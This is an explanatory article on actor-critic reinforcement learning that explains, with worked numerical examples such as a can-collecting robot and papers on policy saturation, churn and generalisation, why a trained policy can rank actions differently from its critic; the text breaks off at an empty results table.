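# How a policy trained by a critic can come to act against that critic's judgement

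## What are an actor and a critic, and what does it mean for them to disagree?

Actor-critic methods are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, and actions followed by more reward become more likely. The program has two learned parts: an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The difference between the critic's estimate and what then happens is used to adjust the actor. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes an early version, in which two simple neuron-like units learned to balance a pole on a moving cart.

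Engineers now use the design and close relatives of it widely. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), lists acrobatic helicopter autopilots and the Go-playing program AlphaGo among the major applications. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the split between actor and critic as the basis of many current algorithms for robot control. Developers of language models have used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method, to tune their models to human feedback. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) ranks PPO among the most widely used methods in the field. Some language-model training has no critic, only a grader, which is a person, a test or another model that scores the finished output.

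In most of these systems, the actor can run without the critic once training is over. Its behaviour still reflects the feedback it received in training, but in a new situation it may pick an action that the critic would score badly, or pass over one that the critic would score well. Saying exactly when this has happened requires a few definitions.

### A robot that collects cans

Sutton and Barto's textbook has an example small enough to work through by hand. A mobile robot with a rechargeable battery collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step the battery is either high or low, and this is the robot's "state". The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also drive home to recharge. The reward function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, gives 1 for each can and −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot. After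 a rescue, the robot starts again with a full battery.

The book leaves the remaining quantities as symbols, so this example uses invented figures to keep the arithmetic short. A successful search collects four cans, and a period of waiting collects one. A search that starts with a high battery always succeeds, but half the time it leaves the battery low. A search that starts with a low battery succeeds one time in five, leaving the battery low, and otherwise ends in a rescue.

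What training aims at is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Real systems usually set it close to 1. Here it is 0.5, so the next reward counts in full, the one after it counts half, and the one after that counts a quarter.

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. The actor is the learned part that holds the policy. Suppose that at some point in training the robot always searches when its battery is high. When the battery is low, it searches half the time, recharges half the time, and in practice never waits.

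### What the critic estimates

There are two quantities that a critic might estimate. The value of a situation, V(s), is the expected return from starting there and following the current policy from then on. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following the current policy afterwards. Subtract one from the other and the result is the advantage:

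$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

This measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy does on average in that situation.

For the robot, V is 6 when the battery is high and 2 when it is low. On a high battery, a search brings 4 now, and the next situation is worth 6 or 2 with equal chance. That averages 4, which the discount halves to 2, for a total of 6. On a low battery, recharging earns nothing now but leads to a full battery, so its Q is half of 6, or 3. Searching on a low battery yields 4 plus half of 2, or 5, one time in five. The other four times it yields −3 plus half of 6, or 0, so its Q is 1. The robot chooses between recharging and searching with equal chance, so V is the average of 3 and 1, which is 2. Recharging therefore has an advantage of +1 and searching an advantage of −1. Waiting also has a Q and an advantage, even though the robot never waits. It would bring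 1 now plus half of 2, so its Q is 2 and its advantage is 0.

A critic is a learned estimate of these true values, and it can be wrong. For this robot it could be a table of two numbers, but in a modern system it is usually a neural network.

Most of the confusion about disagreement comes from mixing up the reward function, the critic and the actor. The reward function counts cans and rescues without predicting anything. The critic predicts the reward that will accumulate over time, which is why Sutton and Barto call rewards "in a sense primary" and values secondary. In a common arrangement, the actor keeps a preference for each action, and a formula called soft-max turns the preferences into probabilities (each action's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its preference). The actor's numbers don't predict anything. A preference of 3 for recharging would mean only that recharging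 is more likely than actions with lower preferences, not that it would yield three cans.

V and Q also depend on the policy, so they change when the actor changes. Suppose the actor starts recharging whenever the battery is low. V then rises from 2 to 3.2 for a low battery and from 6 to 6.4 for a high one, though nothing in the office has changed. Waiting on a low battery, which used to be exactly average, is now 0.6 worse than average. The critic therefore has to keep updating its estimates as the actor learns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the first convergence proof for actor-critic learning with approximate critics, by Konda and Tsitsiklis in 2000, assumes that the critic learns much faster than the actor. Practical systems may not meet that assumption, and a critic that lags behind scores actions using values for an earlier policy.

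### One step of learning

The robot takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new situation. The critic error, which the literature calls the temporal-difference error, compares what happened with what the critic had estimated:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The temporal-difference error is the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value of the current one. Training uses it to adjust both the actor and the critic.

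$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha_c\,\delta_t$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_a\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the actor's adjustable numbers, and the two alphas are step sizes that scale each update. The ∇ term gives the direction to change θ to make the action just taken more probable. A positive error moves θ in that direction, and a negative error moves it the opposite way.

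The table shows one update from a low battery, each time starting with equal probabilities of searching and recharging and using an actor step size of 0.4.

| What happens | Reward | Battery afterwards | Critic error | Chance of searching next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot recharges | 0 | high | 0 + 3 − 2 = +1 | 40% |
| Robot searches, battery lasts | 4 | low | 4 + 1 − 2 = +3 | 77% |
| Robot searches, battery dies | −3 | high, after rescue | −3 + 3 − 2 = −2 | 31% |

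Recharging became more likely even though it earned nothing, because the critic estimated that a full battery is worth 6. A single lucky search pushed the actor strongly towards searching, which is the worse choice on average. The critic error is only a one-sample estimate of the advantage. For searching, it is +3 one time in five and −2 the other four times, which averages to −1, the true advantage. Over many trials the unlucky searches outweigh the lucky ones, but after only a few trials the policy can be far from what the averages would produce.

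The critic's table is also updated. With a critic step size of 0.1, a rescue lowers the estimate for a low battery from 2 to 1.8. Sutton and Barto point out that the critic's update shrinks the error towards zero, whereas the actor's update shifts probability towards actions that make the error positive. They also note that in this design the actor never receives the reward directly, and a critic that estimates V never receives the action. The reward therefore affects the actor only through the critic's error.

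One can also train an actor without a critic, by waiting until the end of an episode and using the actual return, as the method REINFORCE does. That feedback is right on average but very noisy. Feedback that uses the critic's estimates is steadier and arrives at every step, but it inherits the critic's mistakes. *Actor-Critic Methods*, Liu's notes for a Stanford course, describes the settings in between, where the feedback counts several steps of real reward before using the critic's estimate for the rest. The more steps it counts, the less the critic contributes. (Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for a value estimate that is updated using its own estimates for later states. In ordinary use the word covers nearly any learned value function that helps to train an actor.) The critic's share in training the actor therefore varies between systems, and an actor that got most of its feedback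 from real returns may never have followed the critic closely.

### Scoring an action before or after it happens

A critic that estimates V takes only the situation as input. When the battery is low, it outputs 2 whether the robot is about to search or to recharge. The critic error gives information about the chosen action only once the reward and the next situation are known. The critic can still be used to compare actions in advance if something can predict where each one leads. Sutton and Barto's noughts-and-crosses player looks up the value of each position it could move to, because the rules of the game determine what the board will look like. A robot in an office has no such rules to rely on unless it has learned a model of its surroundings.

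A Q critic scores a situation and an action together, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, introduces the critic in this form. It can score any action, including one the robot has never taken, and several widely used algorithms rely on that. In soft actor-critic (SAC), for instance, training shifts the actor towards actions with high Q scores, and the critic learns from a store of old experience. The critic's target for each stored step is the reward plus the discounted Q score of the next situation, evaluated at the action the current policy would take there, even if that action isn't in the store.

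A Q critic always returns a number, even for an action never tried in that state, so the number can be very inaccurate. If the robot kept its Q scores in a plain table and had never waited on a low battery, the entry for waiting would still hold its initial value. If that was 0, the critic would rank waiting below searching, even though the true value of waiting is 2 and that of searching is 1. A neural network fills such gaps by generalising from similar cases, which can work well or badly. Liu warns that the training targets become sensitive to this extrapolation, and that in methods where the actor outputs a single definite action, the actor directly follows the critic's overestimates.

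### Three comparisons that people run together

An actor and a critic disagree when the actor favours an action that the critic scores below average for the situation, or avoids one that the critic scores above average. The actor favours an action by giving it a high probability compared with the alternatives, and avoids it by giving it a low one. The critic's current score, the score it would give after a trial, and the reward itself can all differ, and a claim of disagreement may rest on any of them.

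Just after its lucky search, the robot searches 77% of the time on a low battery. If it has a Q critic with the correct scores, 1 for searching and 3 for recharging, then the actor favours the action that the critic scores lower. Anyone with access to both can see this by comparing their numbers, without running the robot. With a V critic, the comparison would also require a model of the office. Designers often want a policy to keep trying actions that score a little worse (SAC's objective includes a bonus for randomness), so a modest probability on a low-scoring action isn't a sign of disagreement. Favouring the lower-scoring action, as the robot does here, is much better evidence.

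Suppose the robot, with its old even split and old scores, moves to an office where the staff hand ten cans to any robot that waits. It does not wait, because its training gave it no tendency to. The Q critic's scores show nothing odd, since waiting still scores 2, which is exactly average. If the robot did wait, the critic error would be 10 + 1 − 2, or +9, three times the largest error so far. The actor is therefore avoiding an action whose score the critic would raise if the robot took it. A person who avoids heroin, which would register as intensely rewarding if taken, seems to be in a similar position. Claims like these concern feedback that has not occurred, so evidence for them has to come from making the action happen and recording the result, or from a very good argument about what would follow.

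"What the critic would register" is also ambiguous. On the first trial the error is +9. If the robot kept waiting every time its battery was low, the value of a low battery would climb to 20, and the error for waiting would fall to 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. The critic would then assign the situation a very high value but give no feedback about the action. "The critic would love it" could therefore refer to the large first error or the high settled value, which affect an actor quite differently.

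The remaining comparison is between the actor and the reward that actually arrives, without the critic. It needs the return because single rewards mislead. Recharging always gives a reward of 0, yet it is the best thing the robot can do on a low battery. Suppose that the charger breaks and a faulty gauge reads "high" after every docking. When the robot docks, the critic error is still +1. The actor and critic both favour docking, so they do not disagree. The robot then goes off to search, runs out of power in a corridor, and gets a reward of −3. Even if its prospects after the rescue are as good as they were before, docking is now worth 0, which is less than the 1 that searching is worth.

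The correction also goes to the wrong action. The critic error on the failed search is −3 + 3 − 6 = −6, and it counts against searching on a high battery, the action the robot took last. The feedback for docking turns negative only after many such failures have lowered the estimate for a high battery.

An agent that earns little reward in a new setting may therefore have an actor that departs from a sound critic, or one that agrees with a mistaken critic. Conversely, an actor may earn more reward by departing from a badly mistaken critic. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the critic's output as well as a count of the cans, but many experiments report only the score.

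## Why does a policy not simply do what its critic rates highest?

An actor trained entirely on a critic's feedback often ranks actions differently from the critic. This happens even in the simplest kind of system, where the actor and the critic each keep a table of numbers and no neural network has to generalize to unfamiliar cases. Training only makes small adjustments to the actor's preferences, up or down, and these adjustments explain most of the difference between the two rankings.

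### How one preference changes

Written out in full, with θ(s, a) for the preferences, the soft-max formula is:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(s,b)}}$$

Only the gaps between preferences affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every preference changes none of them. With two actions, a gap of 1 makes the action with the higher preference 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 7 makes it about 1,100 times as likely.

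When the robot takes action *a*, the actor's update from the previous section, applied to a soft-max table, changes the robot's preference for *a* by αδ(1 − π(a|s)) and its preference for every other action *b* by −αδπ(b|s). Here α is the actor's step size and δ is the critic error.

To get the average change in the preference for *a*, add up everything that could happen. The robot takes *a* with probability π(a|s), and if the critic is accurate, the error then averages A(s, a). It takes some other action *b* with probability π(b|s), and the error then averages A(s, b). Leaving out the *s* for brevity:

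$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta(a)] = \alpha\,\pi(a)A(a)\,(1-\pi(a)) - \alpha\,\pi(a)\sum_{b\neq a}\pi(b)A(b) = \alpha\,\pi(a)\Big[A(a) - \sum_{b}\pi(b)A(b)\Big]$$

The last sum is the average advantage over all the actions. It equals zero by definition, because an advantage measures distance from the average. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta(a)] = \alpha\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

The expected change is the learning rate times the action's probability times its advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the general version, which also multiplies by how often the policy visits the situation.

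The can-collecting robot's updates match the formula. On a low battery the robot recharged half the time, recharging had an advantage of +1, and the step size was 0.4, so the formula gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2. Recharging raised the preference for recharging by 0.2, an unlucky search raised it by 0.4, and a lucky search lowered it by 0.6. Weighted by how often each occurs, these changes average 0.2.

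The formula gives the change in a preference, so the preference itself is the total of all the changes so far. The critic's score is multiplied by π(a), which comes from the actor, before it affects the preference.

### Old feedback stays in the total

Unroll the update over many visits and the preference is its starting value plus a running sum:

$$\theta_T(a) = \theta_0(a) + \alpha\sum_{t<T} \pi_t(a)\,A_t(a)$$

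Each advantage in the actor's sum was computed from the critic at time *t* and applied to the policy at time *t*. Old advantages keep their full weight in the sum, so feedback from the start of training counts as much as an equal amount from the end. In the critic's table, old estimates fade. With a critic step size of 0.1, each visit keeps 90% of the old estimate and mixes in 10% of the new target, so after 22 visits the original estimate counts for less than a tenth.

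A policy's preferences build up from the critic's past scores, which can become outdated because the value of an action changes as the policy does. A robot that can't yet steer through a doorway rightly gets poor scores for heading towards the room beyond it. Once its steering improves, heading there is worth much more, but the policy still has the preference against it that it built up earlier.

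Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, worked out how long such a preference takes to undo. In their example, there is one situation with two actions. The critic scores the first action 1 and the second 0 for *n* updates, and then the scores swap. They proved that a soft-max actor needs at least *n* updates with the swapped scores to get back to where it began. The table shows a case where the two actions start out equally likely, each set of scores lasts 100 updates, the step size is 0.4 and every update equals its expected value.

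| Updates since the scores swapped | Action the critic scores higher | Chance that the actor takes the other one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | second | 99% |
| 50 | second | 97% |
| 90 | second | 87% |
| just over 100 | second | 50% |

Throughout that time the actor and the critic disagree, as defined in the previous section, even though both are working correctly. They disagree because the critic's table is up to date while the actor's reflects a longer history.

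Practitioners often reduce the step size as training goes on, which makes the wait longer. Laroche and Tachet des Combes showed that if the step size falls in proportion to 1/√t, undoing 100 updates takes at least 261. Chains of decisions take even longer to correct, because an early choice starts to get the right feedback only after the later ones have flipped. In an artificial chain built to show this effect, ten decisions need at least 512 updates. They concede that this chain overstates the problem, since it requires enormous rewards. They also ran experiments on a milder version, in which the agent could step off a line at once for a reward or walk to the end for one worth 25% more. The ordinary update still lagged well behind the alternatives.

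One of those alternatives uses only the critic's current scores. At each visit it pushes up the highest-scoring action, by an amount that depends on how improbable that action still is. Undoing 100 updates then takes at most 13. But the rule ignores how large the difference in scores is, so a noisy critic can make the policy swing erratically. Laroche and Tachet des Combes found that when rewards and transitions were highly random, the rule did worse than the ordinary one unless the agent also learned from plenty of exploratory data. The ordinary update averages out lucky searches because past updates keep affecting the policy, so removing the lag means losing some of that averaging.

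### Rare actions get little feedback

Suppose the robot has two routes to its dock. The corridor has a reward of 0, and a shortcut across a wet floor has a reward of −1. No trip affects later ones, so an action's value equals its reward. With a step size of 0.4, the preference for the corridor exceeds the preference for the shortcut by 7 after about 1,400 trips. The robot then takes the shortcut about once in 1,100 trips.

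Then someone mops the floor and leaves ten cans on it, and the shortcut's reward rises from −1 to +10. The robot takes the corridor on its next trip, so nothing changes. There is a 40% chance that it doesn't try the shortcut in the next 1,000 trips. When it does, the error is about +10, which raises its preference for the shortcut by 4 and lowers its preference for the corridor by 4. Nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for that first try, because one step takes the gap between the preferences from 7 to −1.

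A smaller step size is steadier, but it needs more than one lucky try. At 0.01, the first try narrows the gap only from 7 to 6.8, and the robot then makes about 900 trips before the next one. Reaching an even split takes about 40 tries, or roughly 6,000 trips on average.

Whether there is any disagreement to observe in the meantime depends on the critic:

- A V critic's estimate stays near 0, since the corridor pays 0, and nothing in it marks the shortcut as good. Even after the first try, which lifts its estimate to 1, the following corridor trips bring the estimate back to about 0.1 within 22 visits.
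- A Q critic that learns only from this robot's trips keeps the shortcut at −1 until the first try. That one try moves the score to +0.1 (with a step size of 0.1), just above the corridor's 0.
- A Q critic that also learns from other data, such as the trips of a second robot that explores more, registers the change without the first robot's help. After 30 shortcut trips by the other robot, its score for the shortcut is about 9.5.

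The last of these gives the plainest disagreement. The critic scores one action near 10 and the other at 0, but the actor picks the second more than 999 times in 1,000. Some methods give the critic's scores directly to the actor and update the preference for every action at each visit, so learning doesn't have to wait for the robot to try the shortcut. But the expected update is still multiplied by the action's probability. At a step size of 0.4 and a score of 10, the first update adds only 0.4 × 0.0009 × 10, or about 0.004, to the shortcut's preference. After 130 such updates the robot still takes the corridor more than 98% of the time, and then it switches to the shortcut within the next dozen or so. At a step size of 0.01, the whole process takes about 5,500 updates.

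Mei and colleagues showed that a policy can be slow to favour the highest-scoring action even with exact scores and no sampling, because each action's update is scaled by its current probability. They gave a policy three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The policy first moved towards the action with a reward of 0.9 and took more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. When they swapped the first two probabilities, so that the best action started at 5%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. With the original probabilities, the average reward at the first update is 0.149, so the best action has an advantage of 0.851 and the second-best 0.751. Multiplied by their probabilities, these become 0.0085 and 0.0376, so the second-best action's preference grows more than four times as fast in that update.

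Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call what happens next self-trapping. Once the policy concentrates on a mediocre action, any worse action it still sometimes takes pulls the average payoff below the mediocre action's payoff, which gives the mediocre action a positive advantage. Suppose the probabilities in the example have become 0.1% for the best action, 98.9% for the mediocre one and 1% for the worst. The average payoff is then 0.892, so the best action has an advantage of 0.108 and the mediocre one an advantage of only 0.008. The critic ranks the best action first, but each advantage is multiplied by the action's probability, so the mediocre action's preference grows about 70 times as fast. The actor therefore moves further from the critic's top choice while following the critic's feedback exactly.

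The policy also changes little when its favoured action gets worse. Suppose the gap is again 7 and the shortcut's payoff is still −1, but the corridor floods and its payoff drops from 0 to −5. The first flooded trip produces an error of −5. But the update for an action just taken carries the factor 1 − π, which is now 0.0009, so the corridor's preference falls by only about 0.002. Meanwhile the V critic quickly lowers its estimate, which reaches about −4.5 after 22 trips, and the errors shrink to −0.5. By the time the errors vanish, they have narrowed the gap only from 7 to 6.96. The robot keeps driving through the flooded corridor, and its trips no longer produce errors that would change the policy.

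Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, describe this as a general problem and call it policy saturation. It can follow a change in the environment, a run of unlucky samples, or pre-training on a slightly different task. Near saturation, both the average update and its random variation shrink towards zero, so the actor gets little signal to correct its policy and little noise that might change it by chance. Their remedy drops the 1 − π factor and changes only the preference for the action taken, by αδ. In the flooded corridor, that would lower the preference for the favoured route by 2 on the first trip and make the preferences for the two routes equal after about four trips. The method works because the critic is out of date during those trips. With a fully current baseline, the errors would be close to zero from the start, and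 only noise in the rewards would move the preference.

### Preferences depend on what the alternatives were

A preference built from advantages reflects only how an action compared with the others available at the time, not how good it was in absolute terms.

Suppose four coloured buttons always appear in the same two pairs. Red gives a reward of 1 and appears with grey, which gives 0. Blue gives 9 and appears with green, which gives 10. The actor keeps one preference per button, starting at 0, and chooses by applying soft-max to the preferences of the two buttons it is shown. The Q critic learns the reward for each button.

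| Pair | Average payoff at the start | Advantages at the start | Preferences after 100 expected updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1) and grey (0) | 0.5 | red +0.5, grey −0.5 | red +2.1, grey −2.1 |
| Blue (9) and green (10) | 9.5 | blue −0.5, green +0.5 | blue −2.1, green +2.1 |

When the actor is shown red and blue together, the gap of 4.3 in favour of red makes it choose red about 99% of the time, although red gives a reward of 1 and blue gives 9. The critic scores both buttons exactly right and rates blue higher. An actor with a separate table entry for every pair would not make this mistake, because it would have no preference between the buttons in a new pair. This actor makes it because it carries its preference for each button into new pairs, even though it learned that preference by comparing the button with a different one. Experimenters have run versions of this test on people.

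More practice on the old pairs strengthens the actor's mistaken preference for red. After 1,000 updates instead of 100, the gap between red and blue is 6.7, and the actor picks blue about once in 800 tries. Practice on the red-blue pair would correct this fairly soon, but only if the actor is still learning. If a V critic has settled on a value of 1 for the pair because the actor nearly always picks red, the first pick of blue produces an error of +8. At a step size of 0.4, that one update is enough to reverse the preference.

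Training on raw rewards, without subtracting the critic's baseline (its estimate of the reward), would on average still lower the policy's preference for blue. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the known result that, at a fixed policy, any baseline that doesn't depend on the action gives the same expected update as no baseline. With no baseline, picking blue brings a reward of 9 and raises the preference for blue, but picking green brings 10 and on average lowers the preference for blue by more. This comparison between the two rewards comes from soft-max, so it remains when the critic's baseline is removed.

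A baseline does change the direction of individual updates. Liu and colleagues describe the value estimate as a moving bar that an action must beat to be reinforced. They studied a critic that serves several environments without being able to tell them apart. In one example, three actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in one environment and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in another. If all three are equally likely, the correct averages are 0.9 and 0.2, but a shared critic learns 0.55 for both. The worst action in the first environment then scores 0.25 above the estimate, and the best action in the second scores 0.15 below it. These errors cancel over enough samples, and Liu and colleagues proved that the policy still ends at the best action, but it can take a very different path to get there. In a suite of 16 procedurally generated games, they gave the critic a label for its environment and left the actor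 unchanged, and the overall score on unseen levels rose by 40.8%.

### When the disagreement goes away

For a table, theorists have proved that the ordinary update eventually brings the actor round to the best action in every situation. Mei and colleagues put a rate on it. For a single situation with payoffs between 0 and 1, they showed that after *t* updates the policy falls short of the best possible payoff by at most

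$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t}$$

where *c* is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If the policy begins with *K* equally likely actions, the bound becomes 5K²/t, or 45/t for three actions. If the best action begins at 1%, as in the slow run above, *c* is 0.01 or less and the bound is at least 10,000/t, which promises nothing until *t* is well past 10,000. With many situations the guarantee can be emptier still. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a review, describes constructed problems in which the update takes exponential time or longer even to get moderately close to the optimum. So "eventually" can be longer than anyone will train.

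The proofs also require the actor to keep visiting every situation. Mei and colleagues assume that training starts from each situation with some positive probability, and give an example where leaving one out means the actor's preferences there never change, however wrong they are. Laroche and Tachet des Combes state more exactly that the weights on a situation's updates (the step size times the frequency of visits) must add up to infinity over time. If each weight were half the one before, all the remaining weights would add up to only twice the next one, and a large enough mistaken preference would never be corrected. Policies tend to produce this pattern because an actor that avoids a situation stops collecting feedback about it.

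Designers can force some exploration through entropy regularisation, which gives the policy a bonus for randomness. With two actions, the gap between the preferences then settles at the difference in payoff divided by the strength of the bonus, τ. At τ = 0.2, the corridor's advantage over the wet shortcut (0 against −1) gives a gap of 5, so the robot still takes the shortcut about once in 150 trips and would find the ten cans fairly soon. Mei and colleagues proved that training converges much faster with the bonus than without it. The bonus also makes old feedback fade, because it pulls any larger gap back towards the settled one. However, the policy never stops taking worse actions occasionally, and the bonus doesn't help with the buttons. At τ = 0.2, red ends 5 above grey and blue ends 5 below green, so a red-blue pairing still goes to red. The actor now matches the critic perfectly within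 each pair, but its training never compares the pairs with each other.

All of this assumes accurate scores. In *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis come close to guaranteeing them by making the critic learn faster than the policy changes, so it has nearly caught up with each small change before the next. They also show that the critic's inputs should be rich enough to represent every direction in which the actor can adjust. A full table of Q scores meets that condition automatically, but a compact neural network may not.

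*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the convergence proof for actor-critic methods guarantees only a stationary point, where the expected update is zero. The actor and the critic can still disagree there. The update weights each action's advantage by the action's probability, so it is close to zero when the advantages are, and also when the actions with large advantages have almost no probability. A robot stuck on the corridor with ten cans on the shortcut is very nearly at a stationary point, because it almost never takes the shortcut.

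The critic's error depends partly on how much slower the actor moves than the critic. *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) gives this error as a sum of terms, one of which comes from the actor's drift and shrinks as 1/t^{2(σ−ν)}, where σ and ν set how quickly the actor's and the critic's step sizes fall. Halving the drift term takes 32 times as many steps if σ exceeds ν by 0.1, and about six times as many if it exceeds ν by 0.2.

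A fast critic isn't necessary, however. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) makes the actor learn faster than the critic, proves that this also converges, and reports similar or slightly better results on small grid worlds. The faster actor has time to settle on whatever the critic currently scores highest, so the two should agree for most of training. The lag shows up instead as error in the critic's scores.

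### When the critic's top choice keeps moving

The critic's ranking changes when the world or the policy does, but in large systems it also changes from one update to the next for no good reason. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents with no separate actor, which simply take the action with the highest Q score. On Atari video games, a single training update changed the top-scoring action in about 10% of situations. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000. In Pong, each update still changed the top action in about 5% of situations after the agent's play had stopped improving.

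An actor that sums feedback over many updates can't follow a critic whose top-rated action changes this often, and probably shouldn't. If an actor disagrees with the latest version of its critic in a few per cent of situations, this churn alone might account for it. Comparing the actor with several successive versions of the critic would help to separate lasting disagreements from passing ones, as would ignoring cases where the critic's top two scores are nearly equal. Schaul and colleagues found less churn where the gap between those scores was wider.

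Designers sometimes make a policy lag behind its critic deliberately. Liu's course notes describe the common practice of computing training targets from a slowly updated copy of the critic, and some algorithms update the critic several times for each update of the actor. Both methods make training steadier but let the behaviour trail the critic's newest scores. Schaul and colleagues tested an extreme lag by having agents act from a copy of the Q network refreshed only every 120,000 frames, or about 7,500 updates. Scores fell in some games. When they also removed the random actions that agents normally take to explore, performance collapsed in most of them, which suggests that constant changes in the network's preferred actions had provided much of the exploration.

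Experiments ruled out several possible causes of churn. It stayed high when the training data was fixed, and when real returns replaced the critic's own estimates as targets. It dropped sharply only when most of the network was frozen and a single linear layer kept learning. In a deep network, many situations share the same parameters, so an update based on one screen of a game also changes the scores for other screens.

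## Why do the actor and the critic judge unfamiliar situations differently?

A neural network applies the same weights to every input, so it produces an output even for a screen or camera image it has never received. For most game-playing agents and robots, nearly every input is new. The actor's and the critic's responses depend on how training on earlier inputs set their weights, and training fits the two to different targets.

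A network that plays games from pixels usually has a stack of layers that turns the screen into a list of numbers, called features, and then a short final layer, called a head, that turns the features into an output. The features together make up the network's representation. The actor's head outputs a preference for each action, and the critic's head outputs a value. The two heads can sit on one shared stack, or each can have its own. When they share, PPO trains the whole network on one combined objective:

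$$J = J_\pi - \alpha_1 J_V + \alpha_2 S$$

J_π rises when actions with a positive advantage become more probable. J_V is the squared gap between the critic's estimate and the return it should have predicted, S is the bonus for randomness, and the alphas weight the terms. Improving J_π requires features that separate situations calling for different actions, while reducing J_V requires features that separate situations leading to different amounts of reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that when the critic's term dominates, the shared features can become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. When the actor's term dominates, the critic can become inaccurate and destabilise training.

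### Two levels that start the same way

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes a simple case where the actor and the critic need different information. It uses Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels are generated by a program, so an agent can be trained on some levels and tested on others. In one of the games, Ninja, the agent sees only part of the level at a time. The goal is always to the right, and reaching it gives a reward of 10.

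Suppose two levels have the same platforms and bombs on the opening screen, but one has a black background and takes 50 steps to finish, and the other has a blue background and takes 200. With a discount rate of 0.99, the values of the two opening screens are:

$$V_{\text{black}} = 10 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 6.1 \qquad V_{\text{blue}} = 10 \times 0.99^{200} \approx 1.3$$

The correct move in both levels is to go right, so the actor can ignore the background. The critic can't, because nothing else on the screen indicates which of the two values is correct. If it predicted the average, 3.7, for both levels, its squared error would be about 5.5 on each. It can remove that error only by memorising that a black background means a short level.

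The advantage depends much less on the length of the level. Standing still for one step delays the reward by one step and reduces the value by 1%, which is 0.06 in the black level and 0.013 in the blue one, so moving right is better in both levels.

In a new level that takes 100 steps, the background is black at the start and turns blue after one step to the right. The true value barely changes with that step, but the critic's estimate drops from 6.1 to 1.3, so the critic error for moving right is 0.99 × 1.3 − 6.1, or about −4.7. Standing still keeps the background black and gives an error of only −0.06. The actor correctly favours moving right, but the critic scores it far below standing still, so further training in the level would push the actor towards the critic's mistake.

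How strongly training pushes the critic to memorise levels depends on the discount rate. In Raileanu and Fergus's example, a trained agent took 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. They trained with a rate of 0.999, so the values at the start of the two levels were 9.8 and 9.5. A critic that predicted the average for both would have a squared error of only 0.016. Even so, their agents seem to have memorised levels. In one Ninja level, the value estimates of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose in nearly a straight line until the agent reached the goal, which requires some information about how many steps remain. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow such a line. Raileanu and Fergus also found that agents trained on more levels gave less varied estimates for the opening screens of different levels.

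Among further agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels, those with larger value errors scored better on unseen levels in most games. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training on more levels makes values harder to memorise and also gives the actor more varied practice. Value errors and scores would therefore rise together even if the critic's accuracy did the actor no harm.

### Giving each part its own network

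Using separate networks could keep the critic's need for level-specific features from harming the actor, but Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) had already found in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that PPO learned far worse on Procgen with two networks than with one. Raileanu and Fergus's explanation is that the actor's feedback is too sparse and noisy to build good features from pixels, while predicting values provides a denser signal.

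Cobbe and colleagues' phasic policy gradient (PPG) uses separate networks for the actor and critic and alternates between two training phases. For 32 rounds, the actor's network trains only on choosing actions and the critic's only on predicting values. In the second phase, the actor's network is trained to predict values through an extra head, with a penalty for any change in its action probabilities. This gives the actor useful features while mostly preserving its behaviour. In the experiments, one pass over each batch of data was nearly always enough for the actor, whereas value training in the second phase kept helping up to about six passes.

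The penalty keeps the actor's behaviour steady only in the situations in the stored data. The underlying features still change, and the penalty does not control how those changes affect behaviour on a new level.

In a method called DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus had the actor's network predict advantages instead of values because they reasoned that advantages carry less information about the length of a level. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the actor's features so that another network can't predict which of two screens from the same attempt came first, which removes information about the steps remaining. They trained each method on 200 levels per game for 25 million steps, with ten runs. The table gives scores as a percentage of PPO's score on the same kind of level, so the two columns can't be compared.

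| Method | Actor's network also predicts | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
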